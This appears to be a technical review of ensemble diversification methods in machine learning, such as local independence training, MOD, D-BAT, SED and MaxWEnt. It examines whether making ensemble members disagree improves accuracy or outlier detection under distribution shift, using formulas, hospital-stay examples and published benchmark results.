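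Even when classifiers are equally accurate, pairwise diversity measures don't fully determine how accurate their majority vote is. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed every way three classifiers could each be right on 18 of 30 cases. In one, the average error correlation is slightly negative, which looks ideal, yet the majority is right on only 17 cases. They also built 14,700 three-member ensembles on real breast-cancer data and found that none of the ten diversity measures had a rank correlation above 0.38 with the majority vote's gain over the best member.

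Recent work on ensembles of large language models shows the same difficulty, though it doesn't concern outliers. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) found that the raw correlation between two models' correct answers explained at most 9% of the variation in the gain from combining them. A version adjusted for the models' accuracies explained 67% on the dataset used to develop the method. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) used the rate at which models failed together on half of the questions to predict whether voting would help on the other half, and the AUC was only about 0.60.

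For regression under shift, *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?* (2026) compared ways to predict how much an ensemble gains from weighting its members differently in different regions of the input space. The best method estimated this gain directly by cross-fitting, which sets the weights on one part of a sample and tests them on another. Across 12 datasets, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the actual gain and was more useful than measuring how much the members' predictions disagreed. But the method needs labels, which a hospital may not have for its most unusual patients.

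## Does training members to have independent gradients improve accuracy on outliers?

Training ensemble members to have independent gradients sometimes improves accuracy on outliers. When Ross and colleagues trained members this way, AUC on the outliers rose clearly on two of their five datasets and barely changed on the other three. In a later comparison on corrupted photographs, the same method gave almost no benefit, although a modified version helped.

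Local independence training (LIT) rewards members whose predictions change differently when an input changes slightly, rather than members that make different predictions on the training points.

### Local independence

Take two members, f and g, and a training point x. Let x_g be the point within a small distance ε of x where g is largest. Then f is locally independent of g at x if f(x_g) = f(x) for every small enough ε, meaning that the small change to x that raises g the most does not change f. Ross and colleagues measure how far two members are from local independence by averaging (f(x_g) − f(x))² over the inputs.

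Finding x_g exactly would take a separate search for every input. For small ε, however, it lies one step of length ε from x in the direction of g's gradient. A first-order Taylor expansion of f then gives

f(x_g) − f(x) ≈ ε ∇f(x) · ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖,

which is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular. Ross and colleagues found that it also helped to divide by the length of ∇f(x), which turns the expression into a cosine. One likely reason is that a member could otherwise lower the penalty just by making its predictions flatter. Squaring the cosine treats opposite gradients as no more independent than parallel ones, so members gain nothing by contradicting each other.

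For M members, the full loss is

L = Σ_m E[−log p(y | f_m(x))] + λ Σ_{l≠m} E[cos²(∇f_l(x), ∇f_m(x))].

The first sum is the members' ordinary log loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One training step looks like this:

```
take a small batch of inputs x with labels y
for each member m:
    f_m    = log-odds that member m gives for each x
    loss_m = average log loss of member m on the batch
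    g_m    = gradient of f_m with respect to each x
for each pair of members l ≠ m:
    c_lm   = (g_l · g_m)² / (‖g_l‖² ‖g_m‖² + 0.000001),
             averaged over the batch
total = sum of all loss_m + λ × sum of all c_lm
adjust the weights of all members to reduce total
```

Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), who introduced the method in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, use the log-odds and the tiny constant to prevent numerical problems. The penalty needs no labels. But it contains gradients, so reducing it requires second derivatives, which take extra memory and time. LIT took about 1.5 times as long to train as random restarts.

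### Two linear members

Suppose two linear models predict how many days longer than average a patient will stay in hospital. They use age (x₁) and a frailty score (x₂), both standardised. Among the training patients the two features are almost equal, so any weights that add up to 1 fit equally well. Ordinary training might produce

f(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ and g(x) = 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂.

The gradients are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and their squared cosine is (0.48/0.52)², or about 0.85. LIT can reduce this to zero without lowering training accuracy by changing the members to f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂.

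A very old but unusually fit patient might have x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −3. The original members predict 0.6 and −0.6, and the LIT members predict 3 and −3. The ambiguity, which is the variance of the predictions, rises from 0.36 to 9. But the average prediction is 0 in both cases, so the ensemble's error is the same. If only frailty matters, so the correct answer is −3, the members' average squared error rises from 9.36 to 18, and the extra ambiguity exactly offsets this increase.

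Independent gradients can therefore make an ensemble much more diverse on an outlier without making it more accurate. Neural networks aren't linear, so their average prediction can change, but the penalty doesn't ensure that it improves.

### How many members can be independent?

With D input features, at most D members can have mutually perpendicular, nonzero gradients at a point. If a weighted sum of such gradients, c₁g₁ + … + c_M g_M, is zero, then taking its dot product with g₁ leaves c₁‖g₁‖² = 0, so c₁ is zero, and the same goes for the other weights. The gradients are therefore linearly independent, and a D-dimensional space can contain at most D linearly independent vectors. With two features and three members, the best arrangement puts the gradients along lines 60 degrees apart, where each pair has a squared cosine of 0.25.

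The data usually limit the number of independent members further. Ross and colleagues note that if the data fully determine the decision boundary, only one accurate model is possible. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez found that training too many members generally led to low training accuracy rather than similar gradients. For instance, if two features predict the label and a third is noise, a third independent member has to use the noise.

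Ensemble size and λ can partly substitute for each other. In the hospital task described below, two members with λ = 1 did about as well as 13 members with λ = 0.005. This is partly because 13 members form 78 pairs, while two form only one.

### Results on five datasets

Ross and colleagues compared LIT with random restarts, bagging, AdaBoost, NCL and amended cross-entropy on five datasets with yes-or-no labels. NCL and amended cross-entropy both reward different predictions on the training points. Each method could use 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 members. Each cell below gives the AUC on the random split, then on the radial split, averaged over ten reruns.

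| | Mushroom | Ionosphere | Sonar | SPECTF | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.86 |
| Bagging | 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.86 |
| AdaBoost | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.86 |
| NCL | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.86 |
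| Amended cross-entropy | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.72 | 0.87 / 0.86 |
| LIT | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.87 |

On the radial split, LIT beat random restarts by 9 points on ionosphere and 4 on mushroom. The differences on the other three datasets were 0 or 1 point. LIT never did worse than random restarts, while NCL and amended cross-entropy both did worse on sonar and SPECTF.

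Tuning on labelled outliers gave LIT an advantage over random restarts. It doesn't explain why LIT beat NCL and amended cross-entropy by 6 points on ionosphere and at least 2 on mushroom, because those methods had just as many settings to choose from.

On ionosphere, LIT reduced the share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order from 13% to 4% on the radial split and from 5% to 2% on the random split. Because it helped on both, part of its advantage on the radial split is probably a general improvement.

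On all five datasets, LIT made the members' errors on outliers much less similar, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.5, compared with 0.9 or more for random restarts. On sonar, the error correlation fell from about 1 to 0.5, yet the AUC stayed at 0.81. The most natural explanation is that the individual members got worse as they became more diverse, as in the linear example. Similarly, on ionosphere, amended cross-entropy had an error correlation of 0.3, close to LIT's 0.2, but its AUC was 6 points lower.

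### Predicting hospital deaths from 1,000 cases

Ross and colleagues also predicted deaths in hospital from laboratory results, vital signs and basic demographics. With the full dataset of about a million cases, LIT and random restarts both had an AUC of 0.750. With only 1,000 training cases, LIT scored highest at 0.711, followed by NCL at 0.697, while random restarts scored 0.684. LIT's drop in AUC was therefore about 40% smaller than that of random restarts.

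This is good evidence that LIT can help when data are scarce, but the task had no split into inliers and outliers. The standard deviation over ten reruns was only 0.001 for both methods, which suggests the reruns used the same 1,000 cases. A different set of 1,000 might give a larger or smaller gap between the methods.

On the full data, tuning consistently selected the weakest penalty available. Ross and colleagues suggest that more explanations can fit the labels when a dataset is small or selectively sampled. A larger sample from the same population rules out some of these explanations, but it can't show which ones hold in regions where that population has no patients. The full-data result therefore doesn't show that LIT is useless on outliers when training data is plentiful.

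The members' gradients may help explain why LIT helped. With 1,000 cases, the average gradients of the LIT members resembled those of a model trained on the full data. Individual members' gradients also made more medical sense. Ordinary networks tended to associate high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, with slightly lower risk, which confused the clinicians. These networks were already using blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney failure. In a two-member LIT ensemble, one member associated high creatinine with higher risk, as the clinicians expected.

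### Why inlier gradients might matter on outliers

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, give the basic argument. Let x be an outlier and x₀ a nearby training point. Then, for member i,

f_i(x) ≈ f_i(x₀) + (x − x₀) · ∇f_i(x₀).

Training makes f_i(x₀) about the same for every member, so any difference between members at x has to come from their gradients, and that difference grows with the distance from x₀.

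An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, turn this into a formula for the variance of the predictions. If the members agree at x₀, then after a step of length k in direction w,

variance ≈ k² wᵀVw,

where V is the covariance matrix of the members' gradients. They study programs that learn to act from a fixed record of past actions, and they use disagreement to avoid risky unfamiliar actions. Pushing the gradients apart cut the number of members needed for one group of tasks from between 200 and 500 to fewer than 50. This supports the link between gradients and disagreement, but their method uses the members' lowest estimate, so it isn't evidence that the average becomes more accurate.

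The formula also shows that the members can disagree in only some directions, because M gradients can differ from their mean in at most M − 1 independent directions. With 60 features and 13 members, there are at least 48 independent directions in which the members don't disagree, to a first approximation. If the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, one of these is the direction of the average gradient. In the linear example, both LIT members predict 3 for a patient with x₁ = x₂ = 3.

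A radial split may contain many outliers of this kind. If age and frailty have a correlation of 0.9, the variance along the direction in which they rise together is 19 times the variance along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Most patients far from the centre will therefore be both old and frail or both young and fit, and the LIT members will agree about them. LIT mainly changes the predictions for patients who break this pattern.

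Whether the change helps depends on what ordinary training would have learned. For the old but fit patient, with a correct answer of −3, the possibilities are:

| Ordinary training relies on | Its prediction | Its squared error | Squared error of the LIT average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frailty | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| Both equally | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Age | 3 | 36 | 9 |

LIT improves accuracy on outliers when normally trained members all rely on the wrong feature, and lowers accuracy when they all rely on the right one. It may have no effect if they already use a blend of the features.

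When several features predict the label, ordinary networks sometimes blend them and sometimes rely on one. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez built a dataset with eight features in which each of four two-feature rules predicted every training label. Ordinary networks learned a dense mixture of the rules, while each LIT member recovered one rule. Teney and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images made of four tiles, each of which predicted the label. These networks used the tile with the handwritten digit and ignored the other three.

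### When independent gradients mean little

Real inputs often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features. In the linear example, the training patients lie near the line x₁ = x₂. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both members' outputs rise at the same rate along this line. Ross and colleagues propose projecting the gradients onto the surface before computing the cosine. If the columns of J are directions along the surface, the penalty becomes cos²(Jᵀ∇f, Jᵀ∇g). Here it equals 1, which is correct because the members agree on every patient on the line. PCA or an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs) can approximate the surface when it is unknown.

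Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez point out an extreme case in images, where two members could recognise the same shapes but have perpendicular gradients because they use alternate pixels.

Members can also easily satisfy the penalty by using a feature that is constant in training. Suppose the first feature is useful and the second is constant. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but members with these gradients behave identically on every training point. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez saw this in image networks, which had very large gradients on pixels that never change. A penalty on large weights discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

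The mushroom data may have the same problem, because a radial split can leave rare categories out of training. This could have helped LIT. In the example, the weights on the constant feature are 1 and −1, so they cancel when averaged, but the arbitrary weights from random restarts might not. Repeating the experiment without the columns that are constant in training would test this explanation.

The cosine between two models' gradients depends on the units of the features. If the second feature is measured in units three times as large, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, 3) and (1, −3), and their squared cosine rises from 0 to 0.64, even though the models' predictions don't change. Ross and colleagues recommend standardising the features. Standardising makes the result reproducible, but it also means assuming that a change of one standard deviation matters equally in every feature.

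**Saturating activations.** LIT worked well in networks with ReLUs or softplus units (smooth ReLUs) but gave inconsistent results with sigmoid and tanh units. Ross and colleagues think this may be because ReLUs and softplus units keep rising in a straight line far from the data, while sigmoid and tanh units level off. A tanh unit's slope, for example, falls from 1 at an input of zero to 0.01 at an input of 3, so the gradient at a training point is a poor guide to predictions farther out.

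### Penalising similar gradients in image networks

Teney and colleagues penalised the dot product of the gradients instead of the squared cosine. One of their tests used photographs of activities in unusual places. For example, the training photographs showed people climbing on rock, and the test photographs showed people climbing on ice. The accuracy of an ensemble of 64 members improved from 63.1% to 66.1%.

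Most of this improvement came from more accurate members, whose average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.4%. The benefit of averaging their predictions grew only from 1.1 to 1.7 points. A simpler penalty on large outputs, which doesn't compare members, produced an ensemble with 65.2% accuracy.

On a second benchmark, Teney and colleagues trained on three visual styles, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested on a fourth. The penalty raised the ensemble's average accuracy from 82.0% to 82.5%, but a random single member trained with the penalty averaged 82.9%, so averaging the members was slightly harmful. They present their method as a way to train many different models so that someone with extra information can pick the best one, rather than as a way to build ensembles.

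*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) tested the squared-cosine penalty on the four-tile images. It used four test sets, with a different tile determining the label in each, and averaged the accuracy of the best model for each set. This average was 62.5% for ordinary training, 63.0% for eight models with the penalty, and still only 71.9% for 1,024 models. Many models had become sensitive to one or a few isolated pixels.

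They then added a second penalty on the distance between each gradient and its projection onto an estimate of the surface containing the images. With both penalties, eight models reached 76.2%. This result strongly supports the concern about data on a surface, although they estimated the surface from unlabelled images that included the test images. Averaging the models failed completely, which isn't surprising because the same image can have different correct labels in different test sets.

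On tissue slides from new hospitals, the squared-cosine penalty raised the best model's accuracy from 68.4% to 74.6%, and projecting the gradients onto the surface raised it to 81.6%. But the penalty also produced models worse than the baseline, and Teney and colleagues used oracle selection to pick the best ones.

### LIT on corrupted photographs

*Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023) compared LIT with ordinary deep ensembles on corrupted photographs. It also introduced FoRDE, which scales each member's gradient to length 1 and pushes the gradients apart. One version of FoRDE treats all directions equally, and another uses PCA to push hardest along the directions in which the training images vary most. All the ensembles had ten members, and the table gives accuracy averaged over 19 types of corruption and five levels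 of severity.

| | CIFAR-10-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 78.1% | 31.8% |
| LIT | 78.2% | 31.2% |
| Members pushed apart in their internal features | 78.1% | 31.9% |
| Members pushed apart in their training predictions | 77.1% | 31.1% |
| FoRDE, all directions equal | 78.0% | not reported |
| FoRDE, weighted by PCA | 80.5% | 32.2% |

LIT made almost no difference on CIFAR-10-C and was slightly worse on TinyImageNet-C, a corrupted set with more classes. FoRDE without the PCA weighting didn't help either, so the weighting seems to account for most of FoRDE's gain. It encourages members to rely on directions in which the images vary a lot and ignore those in which they barely vary.

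The preference for high-variance directions probably isn't the whole explanation. Izmailov and colleagues' prior, which has a similar effect on the weights, raised the ordinary ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C only from 78.1% to 78.7%. Trinh and colleagues argue that diverse gradients and this preference reinforce each other.

FoRDE took about three times as long to train as a deep ensemble. In a separate test with a different network, ten FoRDE members were at least as robust to corruption as 30 ordinary ones. The ten FoRDE members would therefore take roughly as long to train as the 30 ordinary ones, but would need only a third of the computation for each prediction.

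These results are consistent with the gains on ionosphere and mushroom, because blur and noise move an image in different directions from those that separate inliers from outliers in a radial split. But they make it harder to recommend LIT for images without some correction for the surface the images lie on.

### Other ways to make members use different features

Members can also differ in which parts of an input they use. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) compares members' saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that most affect a prediction. In ordinary deep ensembles on four image datasets, members with more similar maps usually agreed more often, so the paper trains members to have different maps. *Novel Ensemble Diversification Methods for Open-Set Scenarios* (Farber, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2022) trains members one after another and makes each disregard the features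 that earlier members learned. It reports higher accuracy than earlier diversity methods on seven datasets, but focuses on settings with unknown classes.

Defences against malicious changes to inputs use the gradient idea more directly. An attacker often follows the gradient to find the small change that most increases a model's error. If the members' gradients point in different directions, a change that causes one member to make a mistake is less likely to affect the others, according to work reviewed in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025). The Taylor argument is more reliable here than for outliers because the attacked input stays very close to the original.

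When members share most of a network, giving them different internal weights doesn't always make their predictions differ. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) varied how differently members weight their shared features and found that greater differences went with more diverse outputs on CIFAR-100, though the relationship levelled off at the extremes. But in Gillis and Spadon's final-layer ensembles, described earlier, nearly perpendicular weights weren't enough to make predictions differ. For a linear final layer, those weights are the gradient with respect to the shared features, so penalizing the squared cosine between members' weights is the same as applying LIT to the features.

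## Does training members to disagree away from the data help?

Training members to disagree away from the training data can make an ensemble much better at recognising outliers. It less often improves the ensemble's predictions on those outliers, because a reward for disagreement contains no information about which member is right.

Suppose two members both predict an 8-day hospital stay for a 97-year-old who will stay 12 days. Training that moves their predictions to 4 and 12 days leaves the mean at 8, so the ensemble's error is the same. But the hospital can now see from the disagreement that the prediction may be wrong, and can ask a doctor.

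Studies of how well ensembles flag outliers usually report a detection AUC, the chance that a random outlier gets a higher uncertainty score than a random inlier. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 on a scale of 100. An AUC below 50 means the ensemble tends to be more confident about outliers than about inliers.

### Why members agree far from the data

When an ensemble has only a few members, they may agree on an outlier by chance. *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls this uncertainty collapse. Suppose that five members' predictions for an outlier are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 days. The standard deviation among the five will be below 5 days about 9% of the time. With 20 members, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

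Enlarging an ensemble can't fix a bias that all its members share. In a one-dimensional example, Jain and colleagues found that even 120 networks agreed too closely in a region to the left of the training data. With that many networks, the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

De Mathelin and colleagues blame common training habits for ensembles disagreeing too little away from the data. Small random starting weights and penalties on large weights both lead to networks with small weights, although networks with large weights may fit the data equally well and extrapolate differently. Choosing settings by their likelihood on inliers adds to the problem, because wide disagreement away from the inliers doesn't raise that likelihood. On a dataset shaped like two interlocking crescents, their deep ensemble learned only boundaries that divided the plane into two halves, and it was confident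 in two corners that had no training points.

### Rewarding disagreement everywhere

Maximize Overall Diversity (MOD), the method of Jain and colleagues, trains the members together on the loss

L = (members' average loss on the training data) − γ · E[variance of the members' predictions at x̃],

where x̃ is a random input and γ sets the strength of the reward. At each step, the program draws a batch of training examples and an equally large batch of random inputs, spread uniformly over the whole range of possible inputs. The random inputs need no labels, so the user only has to know the range of each feature. At test time, the ensemble averages all its members.

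The argument for uniform sampling is that nobody knows which outliers will arrive. Let P be their unknown distribution and Q the distribution of the random inputs. Jain and colleagues measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), and look for the Q that minimizes its worst case. If there are N possible inputs, the worst P puts all its probability on the input that Q makes least likely. If Q gives that input probability q_min, the divergence is log(1/q_min). The uniform distribution minimizes this because it makes q_min equal to 1/N, the largest value possible. With four possible inputs, its worst case is log 4, or 1.39. Lowering the probability of one input to 0.1 raises the worst case to log 10, or 2.30.

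This proof is correct, but it allows for every conceivable distribution, including ones made up of impossible patients. With 100 independent, standardised features, each limited to the range from −3 to 3, a uniformly drawn point lies about 17 units from the centre, while the outliers in a radial split average 10.5. Most of the reward therefore applies to points much farther out than any real patient. The theorem also concerns the mismatch between two input distributions and doesn't bound the ensemble's error.

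Jain and colleagues tested MOD on 38 datasets, each recording how strongly one protein binds to eight-letter DNA sequences. They trained four networks on only 300 of about 32,000 sequences and tested on two kinds of outlier: the 10% of sequences with the strongest binding, and the sequences with more than 80% G or C letters. They also used nine tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets, and held out the rows with the top 5% of labels.

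Only the G and C split is based purely on the inputs. The others select by label, which biases the test, as in the earlier hospital stay example. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) on the G and C split, averaged over the 38 proteins.

| | Outliers rich in G and C | Ordinary sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.1190 | 0.1415 |
| Negative correlation learning | 0.1179 | 0.1403 |
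| Variance rewarded on training inputs only | 0.1177 | 0.1403 |
| MOD | 0.1173 | 0.1394 |

MOD beat the deep ensemble on the outliers for 25 of the 38 proteins, but its error was only 1.4% lower. On ordinary sequences its error was 1.5% lower, so MOD seems to have made the ensemble slightly better in general. Rewarding disagreement across the whole input space instead of on the training inputs made little difference. The test also favoured MOD, because MOD samples uniformly from all eight-letter sequences, which include the test outliers.

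On the UCI datasets, MOD had a lower error than the deep ensemble on six of the nine sets of outliers, tied on two and did worse on one. It also had a better likelihood on six. But NCL, which rewards disagreement only on the training points, had a lower error than MOD on six of the nine. On Boston house prices, MOD cut the negative log-likelihood from 1.59 to 0.57 while the typical error fell only from 0.221 to 0.209, so most of the improvement in likelihood probably came from wider error bars.

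### Using unlabelled outliers

A hospital may have records of unusual patients whose outcomes it doesn't yet know. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, use such unlabelled inputs in a method called D-BAT. They train one network normally, then train a second one to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on the unlabelled inputs. For two classes, the added penalty at an unlabelled input is

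A = −log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of illness that the two networks give. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that they would give different diagnoses if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. If the first network gives 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when the second also gives 0.9, and 0.20 when it gives 0.1. Pagliardini and colleagues tried training both networks at once, but found it unstable.

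In the earlier two-quadrant example, D-BAT would need unlabelled points from the two empty quadrants. If the first network learns the left-right rule, the second can fit the training data and disagree with the first on those points only by learning the up-down rule. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a similar result for two features that predict the label equally well. The average of the two rules is then 50% at every point in the empty quadrants, which clearly signals uncertainty but doesn't predict the label. Someone has to choose the right member to get correct predictions.

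The D-BAT paper tested this training method on coloured digits, where colour and shape both predict every training label but only shape predicts the test labels. Its other tests included birds on misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds), household objects in a new visual style (Office-Home) and tissue slides from a new hospital. The single-model columns compare a normally trained network with the better of two D-BAT members, picked by validation accuracy.

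| | Normal network | Better D-BAT member | Average of two normal networks | Average of two D-BAT members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | 85.8% | 87.5% |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 52.0% | 52.7% |
| Tissue slides | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.9% | 91.9% |
| Tissue slides, unlabelled data from another hospital | 80.3% | 88.8% | 80.9% | 85.9% |

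The gain on coloured digits depends on choosing the right member. Both members can fit the training labels, so choosing between them requires labelled images in which the link between colour and digit does not hold. The results on tissue slides are more encouraging for ensembles, because the plain average improved by 11 points, and by 5 points when the unlabelled slides came from a different hospital from the test slides. On Office-Home, D-BAT barely helped.

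Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the method fails if a network can recognise the unlabelled inputs more easily than it can learn a new feature. This could be a serious problem with a hard radial split, because the second network could learn to copy the first inside the boundary and give the opposite answer outside it. If the first were right about 80% of the outliers, the second would be right about 20%, and neither would have learned anything new about illness.

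DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn developed at about the same time, also needs unlabelled inputs from the shifted population. According to Pagliardini and colleagues, it minimises the mutual information between pairs of members on those inputs, which measures how much one member's answer reveals about the other's. If two members always give opposite answers, each answer fully determines the other, so DivDis, unlike D-BAT, doesn't reward them for contradicting each other on every input. Someone still has to decide which member to trust, and a few labels from the new population would be the obvious guide.

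The same kind of training can also be used to test whether a whole population has shifted. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023) train new classifiers to agree with a deployed model on the training data and disagree with it on a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. If the classifiers can disagree with the model much more often on the new batch than on unseen inputs from the original population, the training data don't determine the answers for the new population, and the shift may be harmful.

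The method keeps the reward for disagreement small enough that fitting the training data comes first. With a batch of n inputs, each disagreement counts 1/(n + 1) as much as one correct training answer. For ten new patients, contradicting the deployed model on all ten counts as 10/11 of a correct answer, which is not enough to make up for getting one training patient wrong. In the reported experiments, the test outperformed earlier ones, particularly with as few as ten new examples. It detects a problem with the population as a whole and doesn't correct individual predictions.

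### Disagreeing on hard training examples

Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED) needs no information about the shift. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, apply D-BAT's penalty to the training examples that the ensemble finds hard. They multiply the penalty on an example by

weight = (ensemble's loss on the example) / (average loss in the batch)².

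Early in training, when the average loss might be 2, an example with a loss of 4 gets a weight of 1. Later, when the average has fallen to 0.5, an example with a loss of 1 gets a weight of 4. The squared denominator keeps the penalty weak until the ensemble is good enough to identify hard examples. To save computing time, each step applies the penalty to only one random pair of members, and the members share a frozen pretrained network except for its last two layers.

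Rubinstein and colleagues trained ensembles on ImageNet and tested them on three datasets with shifted distributions. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier networks misclassified, ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs. The table gives the accuracy of the ensembles' averaged predictions.

| Members | Ordinary | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C, most severe |
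|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 85.4% | 37.9% | 44.7% | 38.5% |
| Deep ensemble, 5 | 85.4% | 39.9% | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| DivDis, 5 | 85.1% | 36.3% | 41.8% | 40.2% |
| D-BAT, 5 | 85.1% | 37.8% | 45.2% | 40.3% |
| SED, 5 | 85.3% | 43.0% | 48.7% | 40.7% |
| Varied training settings, 50 | 85.5% | 42.5% | 48.5% | 39.0% |
| SED, 50 | 83.6% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 39.3% |

With 50 members, SED beat an ensemble with varied training settings by 8 points on ImageNet-A and 5 points on ImageNet-R. It lost 2 points on ordinary photographs, so better ordinary accuracy can't explain the gain. Picking the best member for each test set would have given only 39.0% on ImageNet-A, compared with 50.6% from averaging the members' predictions, so the gain came mostly from averaging. This is some of the best evidence that disagreement can improve an ensemble's predictions under distribution shift.

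The advantage on corrupted photographs is less convincing. The best of five networks trained with different settings reached 40.7% on its own, the same as the five-member SED ensemble. With 50 members, SED had almost no advantage on these photographs.

DivDis and D-BAT did worse than the deep ensemble on ImageNet-R, even though Rubinstein and colleagues gave them unlabelled ImageNet-R images to disagree on. This counts against the idea that unlabelled examples of the shift are enough. But the comparison may be unfair to D-BAT, because Rubinstein and colleagues trained its members simultaneously, which Pagliardini and colleagues had found unstable. The frozen layers also limited which new features a member could learn.

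### Spreading out the weights

Another group of methods makes members' weights differ to try to make their predictions differ too. These methods need no examples of the shift, and they combine all the members. A repulsive ensemble penalises members for being similar to one another. An anchored ensemble gives each member its own random point in weight space and penalises it for moving far from that point, whereas an ordinary penalty on large weights pulls every member towards zero.

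The maximum-entropy method of de Mathelin and colleagues, MaxWEnt, starts from one trained network with weights w̄ₖ. It replaces each weight with a random one,

wₖ = w̄ₖ + φₖzₖ,

where zₖ has mean 0 and variance 1. Training then makes the spreads φₖ as large as possible without damaging the fit, by minimising

E[training loss] − λ Σ log φₖ².

The sum is the entropy of the weights, up to constants. Drawing the weights repeatedly gives as many members as the user wants.

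A linear model shows what this does. Let aₖ² be the average square of feature k in the training data. The random part of the weights adds Σ aₖ²φₖ² to the expected squared error, so the derivative with respect to φₖ² is zero when aₖ² = λ/φₖ². The best spread is therefore φₖ² = λ/aₖ². Weights on features that barely vary in training get the largest spread, because changing them hardly affects the fit. At a new input x, the variance of the predictions is then

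Σ xₖ²φₖ² = λ Σ xₖ²/aₖ².

If the features are standardised, this is λ‖x‖², so ranking inputs by uncertainty is the same as ranking them for a radial split.

A second version, MaxWEnt-SVD, spreads the weights along the principal directions of the data. In a linear model with centred features, the variance of its predictions is λ times the squared Mahalanobis distance. If age and frailty are standardized and have a correlation of 0.9, the simple version gives the same variance, 18λ, to a patient who is old and frail, at (3, 3), and to one who is old but fit, at (3, −3). The SVD version gives 9.5λ to the first patient and 180λ to the second, whose combination of age and frailty is more unusual.

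In this linear case, the average prediction is exactly that of the original model, so MaxWEnt only adds a measure of distance from the training data. The same principle applies to the internal units of a deep network. The weights that follow a rarely active unit vary most, so an outlier that activates the unit causes large disagreement.

Izmailov and colleagues found that random weights on constant inputs made Bayesian averages less accurate under shift, and MaxWEnt is designed to make such weights more random. This helps detect outliers but may harm predictions on them. De Mathelin and colleagues don't recommend MaxWEnt for improving accuracy.

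### Thirteen methods on a PCA split

De Mathelin and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight UCI datasets. The methods had to detect the two ends of the data in the PCA split (extrapolation) and the middle in the reverse split (interpolation). The table gives the average detection AUC for the nine methods that used five networks. It omits the other four, which were single-network versions of the methods in the last four rows.

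| | Extrapolation | Interpolation | Wine, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 75.9 | 67.6 | 38.8 |
| Negative correlation learning | 79.4 | 68.2 | 48.7 |
| MOD | 75.6 | 64.5 | 36.8 |
| Anchored ensemble | 75.8 | 68.9 | 45.8 |
| Repulsive ensemble | 77.6 | 69.3 | 39.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.2 | 64.8 | 64.2 |
| Bayesian networks | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| MaxWEnt | 85.9 | 71.4 | 83.8 |
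| MaxWEnt-SVD | 92.7 | 87.3 | 88.4 |

MaxWEnt-SVD scored 11.3 points higher than the best method outside its family in extrapolation and 18 points higher in interpolation. De Mathelin and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but MaxWEnt-SVD beat the deep ensemble on all eight tables in both extrapolation and interpolation, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. A single MaxWEnt-SVD network averaged 88.2 in extrapolation and 86.1 in interpolation, better than any five-network method outside the family.

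The deep ensemble scored below 50 in four of its 16 tests. A hospital that used an ensemble with such scores to decide which patients to send to a doctor would do worse than if it chose at random. The four scores were 38.8 on wine and 45.4 on kin8nm in extrapolation, and 43.3 on wine and 43.5 on power-plant data in interpolation.

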